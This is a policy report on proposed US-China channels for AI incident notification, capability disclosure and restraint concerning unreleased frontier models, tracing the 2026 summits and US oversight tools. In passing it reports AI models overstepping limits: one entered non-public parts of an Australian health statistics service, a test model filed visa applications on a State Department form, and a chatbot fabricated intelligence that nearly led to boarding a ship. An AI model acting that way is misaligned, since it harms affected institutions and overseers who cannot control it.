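# International communication channels and self-restraint commitments about unreleased frontier AI capabilities

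## What unreleased AI capabilities are and why states would discuss them

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest existing level of capability. Companies usually finish such a model and start using it some time before they release it to the public. During that period, other governments can learn little about what it can do. Researchers and some officials have proposed that states tell each other about these models and their dangerous uses, and promise to limit their own conduct. The main case is the United States and China, whose officials discussed a channel for AI incidents in September 2026. Such a channel would be narrower than what the researchers propose, because a government can report an accident without revealing anything about its companies' unreleased models.

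### From training to release

An unreleased model is one that a company or government is training, testing or using in-house but that the public cannot access. Claude Mythos Preview, from the US company Anthropic, is an unusually well-documented example because Anthropic published a long account of it but declined to put it on general sale.

The developer first trains the model on a very large body of text, then adjusts its behaviour with further training. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos, the company saves "snapshots" of the model during training and keeps several versions, including a "helpful only" one with no safeguards. At this stage only staff know that the model exists, and they have only early signs of how capable it is. With Mythos, those signs were strong enough that Anthropic, for the first time, held a 24-hour review of the model's behaviour before employees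 could use it widely. The company wanted some assurance that the model would not damage its internal systems.

Mythos passed its review, and internal deployment began on 24 February 2026. Internal deployment means that a developer uses its own unreleased model, for example to write code or do research. Developers learn much of what they know about a model during this stage. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* points out that the most worrying behaviour in Mythos emerged only during this monitored use, after the review. A government that had asked Anthropic about the model on the day of the review would therefore have received an honest but incomplete answer.

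The public learned of Mythos by accident. On 26 March, *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing ‘step change’ in capabilities* (Nolan, 2026) reported that Anthropic had left a draft announcement in a publicly searchable data store. The draft described a model "far ahead" of all others in cyber capabilities. Anthropic then confirmed that a small group of customers was already trying it. Outside testers, including government organisations, also examined the model before its announcement for risks such as cyberattack, loss of control and weapons of mass destruction. A foreign government without sources inside the company would have learned of Mythos when the public did, 30 days after internal use began.

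Anthropic officially announced the model on 7 April, with a limited release. Its *Project Glasswing* (2026) named eleven partner organisations, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and extended access to more than 40 others that build or maintain critical software. They could use the model only for defensive security work. Anthropic said it had been discussing the model's offensive and defensive abilities with US officials, but not all of them had access. Nine days after the announcement, Axios' *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026) reported that the White House was still negotiating access for federal agencies.

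Fable 5, a version for everyone, followed on 9 June with safeguards against hacking and sensitive biological questions, as Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported. On 12 June the US government barred non-US nationals from Fable 5 and its restricted counterpart, Mythos 5, but it lifted the ban less than three weeks later. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) criticised the reversal.

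### How far public models lag behind

Mythos was in internal use for six weeks before it was announced, and for fifteen weeks before a comparable model was released publicly. Such delays are not new. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) recounts that OpenAI spent six months on safety work and revisions before releasing GPT-4. Withholding some models permanently may be new. Of 20 researchers who gave that study a clear answer, half expected companies to keep models capable of AI research to themselves, and only a fifth expected public release. The sample is small, and interviewees also named pressures against secrecy: the need for revenue, leaks, and a culture of boasting. One participant expected companies to withhold their largest models and use them to train cheaper ones for sale, which is called distillation. A rival that tested the cheaper models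 would get a poor estimate of what the larger ones can do.

Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) argued in *AI Behind Closed Doors* that the leading AI company may gain more by using a model internally than by selling it if the model can do the work of AI researchers, because it would help the company extend its lead.

The most recent evidence is *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), published on 24 November 2026. Drawing on more than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates, it reported that the two leading US companies hold models far more powerful than their public ones, and that many employees no longer believe the companies can safely release them. These accounts don't establish how large the gap is, and some of the sources have a motive to persuade, since they fear that executives will put profit before safety. But public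 evidence supports them. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased "research" version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open for more than 150 years, and an unreleased OpenAI model helped to produce hundreds of other mathematical results. Neither company denied the gap in the replies that Mills printed. OpenAI pointed to new safety requirements that could slow its releases, and Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe".

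Some people in these debates want future frontier models to stay in internal use permanently. If they prevail, public models will become a much worse guide to what a country's companies can do, both for foreign governments and for the country's own. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) describes the domestic problem as circular because regulators cannot independently determine which internal systems exist or what they can do, and oversight requires information that only oversight could compel companies to disclose.

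Asking only about unreleased models would also miss some internal uses of released ones. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) extends the term "internally deployed" to models that outsiders can also use, if they do sensitive work inside the company, such as generating training data or maintaining the systems the next model depends on. The same model may have fewer safeguards and wider permissions inside the company than outside it.

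### Which uses count as dangerous

Proposals for talks between states concentrate on cyberattack, biological weapons, military command and the automation of AI research, since most of a new model's capabilities do not concern other states.

The evidence is strongest for cyberattack capabilities. In a few weeks of testing, Mythos found thousands of previously unknown flaws, nearly all without human steering, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years and let an attacker remotely crash any machine running it. By June the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). Such flaws can be patched or exploited once found, so learning that a rival has a model like this matters to a state whether the rival intends to defend or attack.

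The evidence is weaker for biological weapons. Anthropic judged the risk of catastrophe from Mythos helping someone make known chemical or biological agents to be "very low but not negligible". It also judged, with substantial uncertainty, that the risk from novel agents would remain low even after a general release. These are a developer's estimates of its own product, and other states have no obvious reason to trust them.

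Military command means using AI to advise on or direct the use of force, including nuclear weapons. Governments are less willing to discuss this use than misuse by criminals or terrorists, because the state itself is the user.

Automating AI research harms nobody directly, but *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) classes a model as catastrophically dangerous if it can substantially help to build a dangerous successor. Barnett argues that training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 specialised chips but running it takes only a few, so a model capable of research could drive rapid progress in places that nobody monitors. Anthropic's threshold for concern is a model that compresses two years of AI progress into one. The company concluded that Mythos did not meet this threshold, though with less confidence than for any earlier model, and its staff reported a fourfold average gain in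 productivity from using it. Of the four uses, this one is the most closely connected to secrecy, because a company can get the full benefit without releasing anything.

### Why a state would tell a rival

Accidents and misuse cross borders. Singer (2026), in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, points out that a model from San Francisco or Shenzhen can cause catastrophic harm anywhere. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described a small instance to Brown (2026), in *U.S. to propose emergency AI notification system with China*. He said that the Chinese model Kimi had sent sensitive Chinese data to Anthropic, and that the episode had helped persuade Beijing of the technology's power. Kimi is an open-weight model, meaning that anyone can download its parameters and run it, so the case supports a channel for incidents more than one about unreleased models.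 However, Mills attributes some of the industry's worst safety events of 2026, including a hack of the model-sharing site Hugging Face, to models that were unreleased at the time.

A malfunction may also look like an attack. Suppose that an American company's AI agent, a program that pursues a task over many steps with little supervision, breaks loose during a test and enters a Chinese power company's network. Chinese defenders would see an intrusion from the United States by a highly capable system. They would have good reason to suspect a deliberate operation, because states do use AI agents this way. Anthropic found a Chinese state-sponsored group using its Claude Code tool against roughly 30 organisations. The stakes are higher with military systems. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) cites a warning that if one country mistakes another's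 military AI accident for aggression, de-escalation would be exceedingly difficult. No such case is on record, so the argument rests on analogy with earlier crises. But a prompt explanation takes little effort, and a technically informed official on the other side could at least check it against the evidence.

The remaining reason, and the one that concerns unreleased models most directly, is that a state may misjudge its rival's lead. A state that underestimates the lead will leave its networks unprepared for the rival's new capabilities, while one that overestimates it may cut corners on safety to catch up or consider disabling the rival's AI project. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) predicts that states will disable a rival's project rather than accept a large disadvantage. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) adds that nobody knows where states' red lines on AI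 are.

Mistaken estimates of this sort may already be shaping policy. Many Americans believe that China is racing to build superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, but *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) finds that China is not obviously talking or behaving that way, at least in public. China's public behaviour would look the same if it had a secret programme. Disclosing capabilities could correct exaggerated fears but could also confirm justified ones, so the case for it is less clear-cut than the case for reporting accidents.

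People in both the United States and China have concluded that their governments should talk directly. Jake Sullivan, national security adviser to President Biden, argues in Asialink's *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* that intense competition makes diplomacy more necessary, and that unofficial meetings of academics and executives cannot replace it. A commentary from Tsinghua CISS, a security studies centre in Beijing, reaches the same conclusion, citing the growing number of incidents with frontier systems.

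### Notification, disclosure and restraint

An incident notification is a message from one state to another that something has gone wrong with an AI system and may affect the receiving state. In September 2026, the United States proposed such a "notification mechanism" for incidents that could affect national security, according to SecurityWeek's *US Proposes AI Incident Alert System in Talks With China* (2026). Elmgren and Koh's *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* gives examples of possible triggers: an autonomous system malfunctions, thieves steal a frontier model and spread it across the world, or a compromised system attacks infrastructure in several countries.

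Capability disclosure means telling another state what a model can do, whether or not anything has gone wrong. For example, Washington would have made a capability disclosure if it had told Beijing in March 2026 that an American company had a model that could find flaws in every major operating system. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) describes a hypothetical US national project that pauses its work, tells China it has done so, and ideally provides evidence of the capabilities of concern that China can verify. Pre-notification is a related step in which a state gives notice before an event such as a large training run or a release.

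A self-restraint commitment is a state's promise to limit its own development or use of a capability, either unilaterally or in return for a similar promise. It might forbid training runs above a set amount of training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Barnett bases a whole regime on such a limit. A state can also make an if-then commitment, which takes effect only when a model reaches a stated capability.

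Notification and disclosure are confidence-building measures, which are usually voluntary steps that reduce the chance of states misreading each other without limiting their forces. The classic example is the 1963 hotline between Washington and Moscow. During the Cuban missile crisis the year before, according to Lawfare, the Soviet embassy sent its messages home by telegraph, and the ambassador could only hope that the messenger would go straight to the Western Union office. The hotline removed that delay without limiting either side's missiles. In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren cite a more recent precedent, the regular talks between the US and Chinese militaries on safety at sea.

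An arms limit restricts what a state may build, hold or use, and a mutual self-restraint commitment on AI would be one such limit. Limits need more verification than a hotline does, meaning checks by other parties that a report is true or that a promise is being kept. This is because a state that receives a false incident report loses some time, whereas a state that keeps to a ceiling while its rival secretly exceeds it may lose its lead.

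The R Street Institute's *AI Dialogue with China* supports crisis channels because they would not constrain American developers, but warns against letting talks turn into enforceable limits, which other countries could use to catch up. Barnett agrees that a state that slows down alone risks falling behind, and concludes that sustained restraint must be mutual and that each side must be able to check the other's compliance.

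## What the United States and China have agreed so far

The United States and China have not agreed to tell each other about unreleased models or to limit them. Since 2024 their leaders have affirmed human control over nuclear weapons, and their officials have held talks on AI and promised to build a channel for incidents. A US official has also described an understanding about military AI, but China's account of the same meeting does not include it. A line about testing methods in a November 2026 speech is the closest either government has come in public to addressing unreleased models.

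### The nuclear statement of 2024

American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss the risks of AI. That November, at a summit in Lima, President Biden and President Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. According to *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, a newsletter article from May 2026, the Geneva talks led to that statement, but the two governments held no further formal talks on AI risks for two years.

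This limit on the use of AI has clearer backing from both countries' leaders than any other, but it is narrow. It covers a single decision and leaves each state free to use AI in the systems that inform that decision, such as early warning of a missile attack. Sun Chenghao, a scholar at Tsinghua CISS whose views the newsletter summarises, treats the statement as an existing consensus that could be expanded. He would bring in Britain, France and Russia and work out more detailed procedures for assessing and controlling risk, but he considers a total ban on AI in nuclear command, control and communications unrealistic.

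The statement came with no means of verification. It also does not cover what a country's models can do, so a government could keep this promise while its companies secretly built systems of any capability.

### From Beijing to New York

Talks became possible again when President Trump visited Beijing on 13–15 May 2026. On 19 May, Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun announced that the two leaders had agreed to a government dialogue on AI (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*, 2026). Guo gave no agenda. Treasury Secretary Bessent said the talks would aim to stop powerful models from spreading to non-state actors. Before the summit, China's ambassador in Washington, Xie Feng, had spoken of a "race to the top" on safety, which suggests a wider interest in how each country builds its own models. Although Bessent's aim sounds more modest because it concerns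 third parties, it could require more disclosure, since two governments can hardly stop a dangerous model from spreading if one of them does not know it exists.

*China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* collects proposals that several Chinese scholars published around the time of the visit. Xiao Qian, also of Tsinghua CISS, called a sweeping framework "unrealistic" and proposed technical exchanges on safety evaluation, scenario exercises and a way to communicate about incidents. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University wanted the two countries to exchange incident reports and testing methods, but only on reciprocal terms, and warned that China would not accept a framework that the United States had defined alone. These scholars do not speak for the government, but the agenda that later emerged looks much like Xiao's list. An essay from the China Institutes of Contemporary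 International Relations, a well-regarded Beijing think tank, cited Mythos, an American model that the public could not yet use, as an example of why AI risks had become a global matter.

Bessent expected the talks to begin within four to eight weeks, but they began after four months. In July, Quartz (2026), citing Reuters, reported that the governments were planning a September meeting, that Bessent would lead the US delegation, and that the other participants and the agenda were not yet settled. The delegations met on 20 September at the headquarters of JPMorgan Chase in New York. Bessent and the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, talked with Vice Premier He Lifeng for eight hours, according to Huxiu's *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026), a commentary on a Chinese business site. They also discussed tariffs and investment, and it is unclear how much of the time was spent on AI.

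China presented the meeting as part of its trade diplomacy. State media announced the AI talks the next day in a report on the trade consultations, carried in China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reported that a Commerce Ministry spokesperson on 24 September called the talks the first dialogue on AI under the two countries' economic and trade consultation mechanism. The earlier AI talks in Geneva were held outside that mechanism. The spokesperson listed points of consensus on tariffs and investment but gave no result for AI.

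Bessent gave more detail, saying that the two sides had agreed on a formal mechanism, including an emergency hotline for AI safety incidents. When a *New York Times* reporter asked Guo on 24 September to confirm this, Guo referred the reporter to China's earlier statements on the trade talks and to the responsible department, according to Yicai's *中美是否同意建立关于AI安全的紧急联络热线？* (2026). China confirmed a channel two days later, after the leaders had met, so Guo may have been leaving the announcement to them.

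A near miss at sea may have added urgency. Huxiu retells a CNN story of 18 September based on four sources. In the spring, during the war with Iran, intelligence analysts at US Special Operations Command used an AI chatbot to help assess a Chinese cargo ship in the Middle East. The chatbot generated a report that the ship was carrying nuclear weapons parts to Iran. Aircraft had taken off and special forces were assembling to board the ship when a senior analyst reread the report and found it baseless. The Pentagon declined to comment, and China's Foreign Ministry said it was not familiar with the matter.

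It is doubtful that the affair produced the channel, although Huxiu's commentator infers this from the sequence of dates. The governments had been planning their meeting since at least July, so a story published two days beforehand cannot explain why they met, though it may have affected what they discussed. The case is more useful as a test of what counts as an incident. Nobody boarded the ship, so if the channel covers only events that actually affect the other country, Washington would not have been obliged to notify Beijing.

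### Two accounts of the Washington summit

Xi made a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September. Before their main meeting, Trump wrote on social media that "Super Intelligence (SI)", his preferred name for AI, would be a big topic but that he wanted to "leave it exactly where it is", as Business Standard's *Trump to discuss AI with Xi* (2026) reported. Sputnik's *白宫：中美两国元首同意将相关新兴技术称为“超级智能”，而非“人工智能”* (2026) reported that Xi told Trump the two countries could compete but should not treat each other as threats, and that they could continue their dialogue, prevent malicious use of AI and keep the technology under human control. It also reported that Trump endorsed dialogue and closer cooperation in his reply.

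Each government then published its own account of the results. The White House released its *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the visit late on 25 September, Washington time. The Chinese list followed on 26 September, and its official English version is Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026). The passages on AI are so alike that the negotiators probably worked from a common draft. Both announce a dialogue on risks and benefits, a next exchange and a bilateral channel for incidents, but the wording differs. The American version, quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), refers to a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", an exchange "by November 2026" and a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". The Chinese version refers to a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", an exchange "in November 2026"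 and a channel for "AI incidents".

The White House reported that the leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". The Chinese list contains no such agreement, and Chinese official texts have kept the old term. Researchers use "superintelligence" in a much stronger sense, so someone who read the American text literally might conclude that the channel covers only systems that do not exist yet. Trump evidently means something broader, since on 29 September he signed an executive order to replace the term "AI" with "SI" (The White House, *Fact Sheet*, 2026). The two names appear to cover the same technology, but neither government has defined it for the purposes of the channel, and an "AI incident" could be anything from a faulty chatbot to the theft of a frontier model.

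The discrepancy over dates is smaller. "By November" allows an earlier meeting, whereas "in November" fixes the month. Sputnik's Chinese translation of the White House text has a third wording, "before November". These differences have had no visible consequence for a meeting between diplomats, but they would be more serious in a rule about how quickly one state must warn another. For such a rule, the two sides would need a single text in both languages.

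At the end of September, the dialogue existed but the channel was still only planned. The White House said the two countries had "established" the dialogue and "agreed to establish" the channel, and the Chinese wording also describes the channel as a future step. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, pointed out that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would tell the other. The governments published no list of triggers like the one Elmgren and Koh had proposed, and their texts on AI contain nothing about capabilities, training runs or releases.

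In the last item on the Chinese list, the two armed forces agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention as soon as possible. The item does not mention AI, but a military channel may be the better route for a case like that of the cargo ship, because it would connect the people who launch and cancel boarding operations. *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News, described no major breakthrough in the summit as a whole. But Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, said in the report that he saw an effort to make stability depend less on the two leaders' personal relationship.

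In the following weeks Chinese officials presented the dialogue as part of a broader effort to govern AI globally. Guo said on 28 September that the United Nations should be the main channel for governing AI and that China was also willing to keep talking with the United States (Wu and Feng, 2026, *外交部：愿同美方通过人工智能政府间对话等渠道保持沟通*). On 23 October Foreign Minister Wang Yi called on the two countries to discuss "globally applicable rules and standards" (Xinhua, 2026, *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance*). Chinese officials have shown more public interest in rules for every country than in a confidential exchange about what the two countries' companies have built.

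### Bessent's agenda for November

In a speech in New York on 10 November, Bessent said Washington wanted the dialogue to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems" and confirmed that the two sides had agreed to set up a direct channel for alerts about serious incidents. He also expected them to exchange best practices for keeping human judgment in command and for "evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", as The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported.

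The remark about testing brings unreleased models into the official conversation, but it concerns testing methods rather than results. An American official could explain how to measure whether a model can find unknown software flaws without revealing how any model scored. Beijing would have learned nothing about Mythos from such an exchange in March 2026. The exchange could still help prepare for capability disclosure, because a report that a model has passed some threshold means little to a government that does not know how the testers measured it. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, thinks cooperation might begin with limited technical exchanges that leave out sensitive details, though distrust could hinder it. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports Chan's view and notes that China's public summary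 did not list testing among the subjects of the dialogue, so its inclusion is so far an American expectation.

Bessent described the channel as a way for either government to quickly notify the other of a serious incident involving its models. He did not limit this to publicly available models, and models also cause incidents while companies are using them internally. OpenAI has disclosed that one of its models entered non-public parts of an Australian government health care statistics service during an internal training and evaluation exercise in June 2026. If that model had entered a Chinese system instead, an honest alert from Washington would probably have revealed something about its capabilities, and perhaps its existence. An incident channel might therefore occasionally lead a government to disclose a model's capabilities, but only after something had gone wrong and only for the model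 involved.

Christopher LaRoche argues in a *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* article, summarised by EconoTimes, that the United States and China still have no shared criteria for when to notify each other and no common understanding of how to respond.

### The Shenzhen meeting

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November in Shenzhen, where China was hosting the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit. Three days earlier, the United States had tightened its restrictions on advanced chips. Some headlines after the meeting credited the leaders with an agreement on "minimum guardrails" for AI. The phrase comes from an interview Trump gave NBC that day. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) quotes him as saying of himself and Xi, "We think it's good to have at least minimum guardrails", and adding that they "didn't get into the definition".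 BigGo Finance is an aggregator, so the wording may not be exact. Even if accurate, the quotes describe a shared attitude, not an agreement with any content. Trump also said the same day that he would not allow strong regulations to control or suppress SI.

Bessent was more specific about military AI. On 20 November he told CNBC that the leaders had agreed to keep people involved in "any military decisions that SI makes" and not to let SI act autonomously in major military actions. Later in the interview he put it more narrowly, saying that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report, includes both statements.

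Under the version that covers any military decision, humans would have to be involved in a drone's choice of target or an air-defence system's choice of when to fire. Under the version that covers launching major operations, the machine could make both choices once a commander had approved the operation. "Involved" is also a weaker word than "control", which Biden and Xi used for nuclear weapons in 2024. In the cargo ship case, humans were involved throughout and still came close to boarding a foreign vessel because of information a chatbot had made up. The understanding would have permitted the whole operation up to the point where the senior analyst stopped it.

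Xinhua's account, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), leaves open which version is right and whether there was an agreement at all. It reports Xi saying that the two countries should strengthen communication to guard against the safety risks of AI and ensure that it always remains under human control. It attributes this to Xi alone and doesn't mention military decisions. That omission is only weak evidence against Bessent's version, because the account also leaves out the dialogue and the incident channel, which China had publicly endorsed in September. Still, a promise that only the United States has described commits China to very little. On 28 November, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported that neither side had explained how the understanding would work.

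It is unclear whether the dialogue itself met in November. Two days before the summit, the governments had announced no separate date for it. The South Korean agency Yonhap, in a report carried by The Korea Times, had taken the "next exchange" to mean the leaders' own meeting in Shenzhen. If that is right, the governments kept their promise on 19 November and the remarks above are the result. But Xinhua's *China, U.S. reach consensus on eight outcomes in Xi's visit* (2026) called the November event the next "round" of the dialogue, which sounds more like another session between officials. Neither the Chinese account of Shenzhen nor Bessent's reported remarks afterwards mention such a session. Bessent presented the military understanding as one of the trip's major achievements, and he would have had good reason to announce a working channel or an agreed threshold for alerts if he had secured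 one.

Trump and Xi expect to hold their fourth meeting of the year at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. Reuters expects them to address tariff cuts and the future of their tariff truce. AI may also come up, because the two sides agreed in Shenzhen to draw up an action plan for a relationship of "strategic stability", and Guo had said in September that the AI dialogue was an integral part of building that relationship. Neither government has said that the plan will cover AI.

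### What is public and what is not

Much of the missing detail concerns who would do the work. Bessent has led for the United States, and the first session took place under a trade mechanism that Vice Premier He leads for China. Neither government has publicly given a role to its AI specialists at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's main technical contact with frontier AI companies, or the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), China's lead AI regulator. Huxiu's commentator also reports that the two sides have not agreed on who decides whether an incident threatens national security, and that China objects to letting one side set the threshold. The report would fit Cai's insistence on reciprocity, but no official has confirmed it.

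| Question | What is public | What is not |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | The dialogue covers "risks and benefits" and the channel covers "incidents". Bessent also expects to discuss testing methods and human control. | A definition of AI or SI for the channel, and whether it covers military systems and near misses |
| Threshold for an alert | Bessent speaks of "serious" incidents. | The criteria, and who applies them |
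| Host agencies | Bessent and the US Treasury have led for Washington. China held the first session under its trade mechanism with the United States. | Who will staff the channel on either side, and whether CAISI or CAC will take part |
| Duty to reply | Nothing | Whether the receiving state must acknowledge an alert, answer questions or take any action |
| Unreleased capabilities | Bessent expects an exchange of methods for testing models before release. Neither government has announced a commitment to disclose what its models can do. | Whether a state must send an alert when the incident involves an unreleased model, and how much it must then reveal |

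## How a government learns what its own companies have built

A government can tell another country about a model only if it knows the model exists and what it can do. It might learn this from testing agreements with companies, legal duties to report, licensing before release, employees who raise concerns, or intelligence work. In the United States, China and the European Union, most of these apply only when a company prepares to release a model or something goes wrong. California imposes the clearest duty to report on models in internal use, but it has no part in the talks with Beijing.

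### American testing agreements

CAISI has voluntary arrangements to evaluate advanced models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and xAI, but it cannot stop a release. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* says CAISI has more expertise in testing such models than any other part of the US government. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), CAISI's earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI gave it access to "major new models" before and after public release. That wording does not clearly cover a model that a company never intends to release.

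The US government tests for nuclear risks separately. Since April 2024, the National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains the US nuclear stockpile, has worked with the national laboratories to test whether Anthropic's models could help someone build a nuclear or radiological weapon. The tests take place in a Top Secret environment. Officials can evidently examine very sensitive capabilities when a company cooperates, though this programme covers only one kind of risk.

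In April 2026 the White House pushed out CAISI's new head, Collin Burns, after four days because of his earlier work at Anthropic. In June officials reportedly told the centre to pause publication of its evaluations. The administration now calls it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. In October the administration was planning to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). A month later the centre still had no permanent leader, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Closer ties to the White House could speed up a decision to share information with Beijing, but they could make other governments less willing to trust the centre's findings.

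Even when one agency knows about a model, others may not. IFP, a Washington think tank, notes that the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which helps defend critical infrastructure, still had no access to Mythos weeks after its release.

### The executive order of June 2026

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June, after Mythos had alarmed officials. Under the order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), agencies develop a classified benchmark of cyber capabilities. A developer can ask the government whether a model still under development counts as a "covered frontier model", and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides. The developer can then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", and can work with officials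 to choose those partners.

Latham & Watkins' *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework* points out that a window before release to trusted partners gives officials earlier access than a window before public release would. Anthropic announced Mythos on 7 April, so a 30-day window before the announcement would have opened on 8 March, twelve days after internal use began. If the customers already trying the model by 26 March had counted as trusted partners, a term the order does not define, the window would have opened by 24 February.

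The order counts back from a model's release, so it sets no deadline for telling the government about a model that stays inside the company, though the developer may still approach the government during development. The designation also depends on cyber capabilities alone, so a model that could speed up AI research or help design a pathogen would not qualify on those grounds. The Congressional Research Service warns that major developers may decline to take part, that the review may be too short to find the risks, and that gathering sensitive model details in federal systems would give attackers a valuable target.

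The administration finished the voluntary framework in August but did not publish it, as CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported. On 9 September, a group of advocates asked the president to release it (ARI, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). It was still unpublished in mid-October, when Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) listed what outsiders could not tell, including which models it covers and whether it bars companies from sharing models with foreign governments. Beijing therefore cannot tell from public documents which American models Washington should know about.

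### Licensing and notice before training

The order says explicitly that it does not authorise compulsory licensing. Yet ten days after signing it, the government used export controls to restrict Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The Center for American Progress describes this step as unprecedented and says it forced Anthropic to withdraw the models. Conner calls the resulting arrangement a "de facto" licensing system. Licensing would give officials strong leverage over a model that a company plans to release, but it could also encourage the company to keep its best model in-house, where it would not need a licence.

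In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposed that companies notify the government before a frontier training run and then submit a risk assessment. Regulators might eventually have to approve the run. Belfield favoured training compute as the trigger because developers often discover a capability only after training or even deployment. Such a notice would cover models that are never released, but it would come before anyone knew what the models could do, so the government would still need test results before it could make a useful capability disclosure.

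The United States briefly had such a rule. President Biden's 2023 executive order required companies to report planned and ongoing training of models using more than 10²⁶ operations. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025.

### The White House Accord and the October demand

On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord, a set of voluntary pledges on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The accord had no deadlines until December. Each company is now to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by the end of that month. By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aims to convene an independent board committee to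 review compliance.

According to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. None of the published deadlines requires a company or its auditor to tell the government what a model can do. The accord may still help indirectly, because a company with a monitoring team and an auditor will find it harder to overlook a dangerous result or later deny knowing about it.

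The administration has taken a harder line on incidents. On 9 October its AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, declared that every AI company must report and repair them. Companies must disclose incidents involving their models "immediately", according to Wallstreetcn's *Anthropic“欺诈性”使用政府系统，迫使白宫出台AI报告强制令*. Aydogan's *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* (2026) notes that the statement gave no penalties or means of enforcement, so it is better understood as a demand backed by political pressure than as a reporting law.

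The case behind the demand shows how late a report can be even when a company cooperates. One of Anthropic's test models had submitted 20 visa applications through a public State Department form, one in May and the rest in August. Anthropic discovered the activity in late September and told the department on 8 October. The department had processed none of the applications, and the model had not compromised the department's systems. But if the form had belonged to a Chinese ministry, Washington would not have known to send Beijing an incident notification until more than four months after the first application.

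### California's rules on internal use

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. Its main duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they set, these developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessments they have made of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. The law defines a catastrophe as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. The risks it covers include models that help with weapons of mass destruction, carry out serious cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight, or evade their developer's control.

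This provision requires companies to report on unreleased models, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. But the company writes both the assessment and the summary, and the provision gives officials no power to test the model themselves. A quarterly report could also arrive after the model's release, as might have happened with Mythos.

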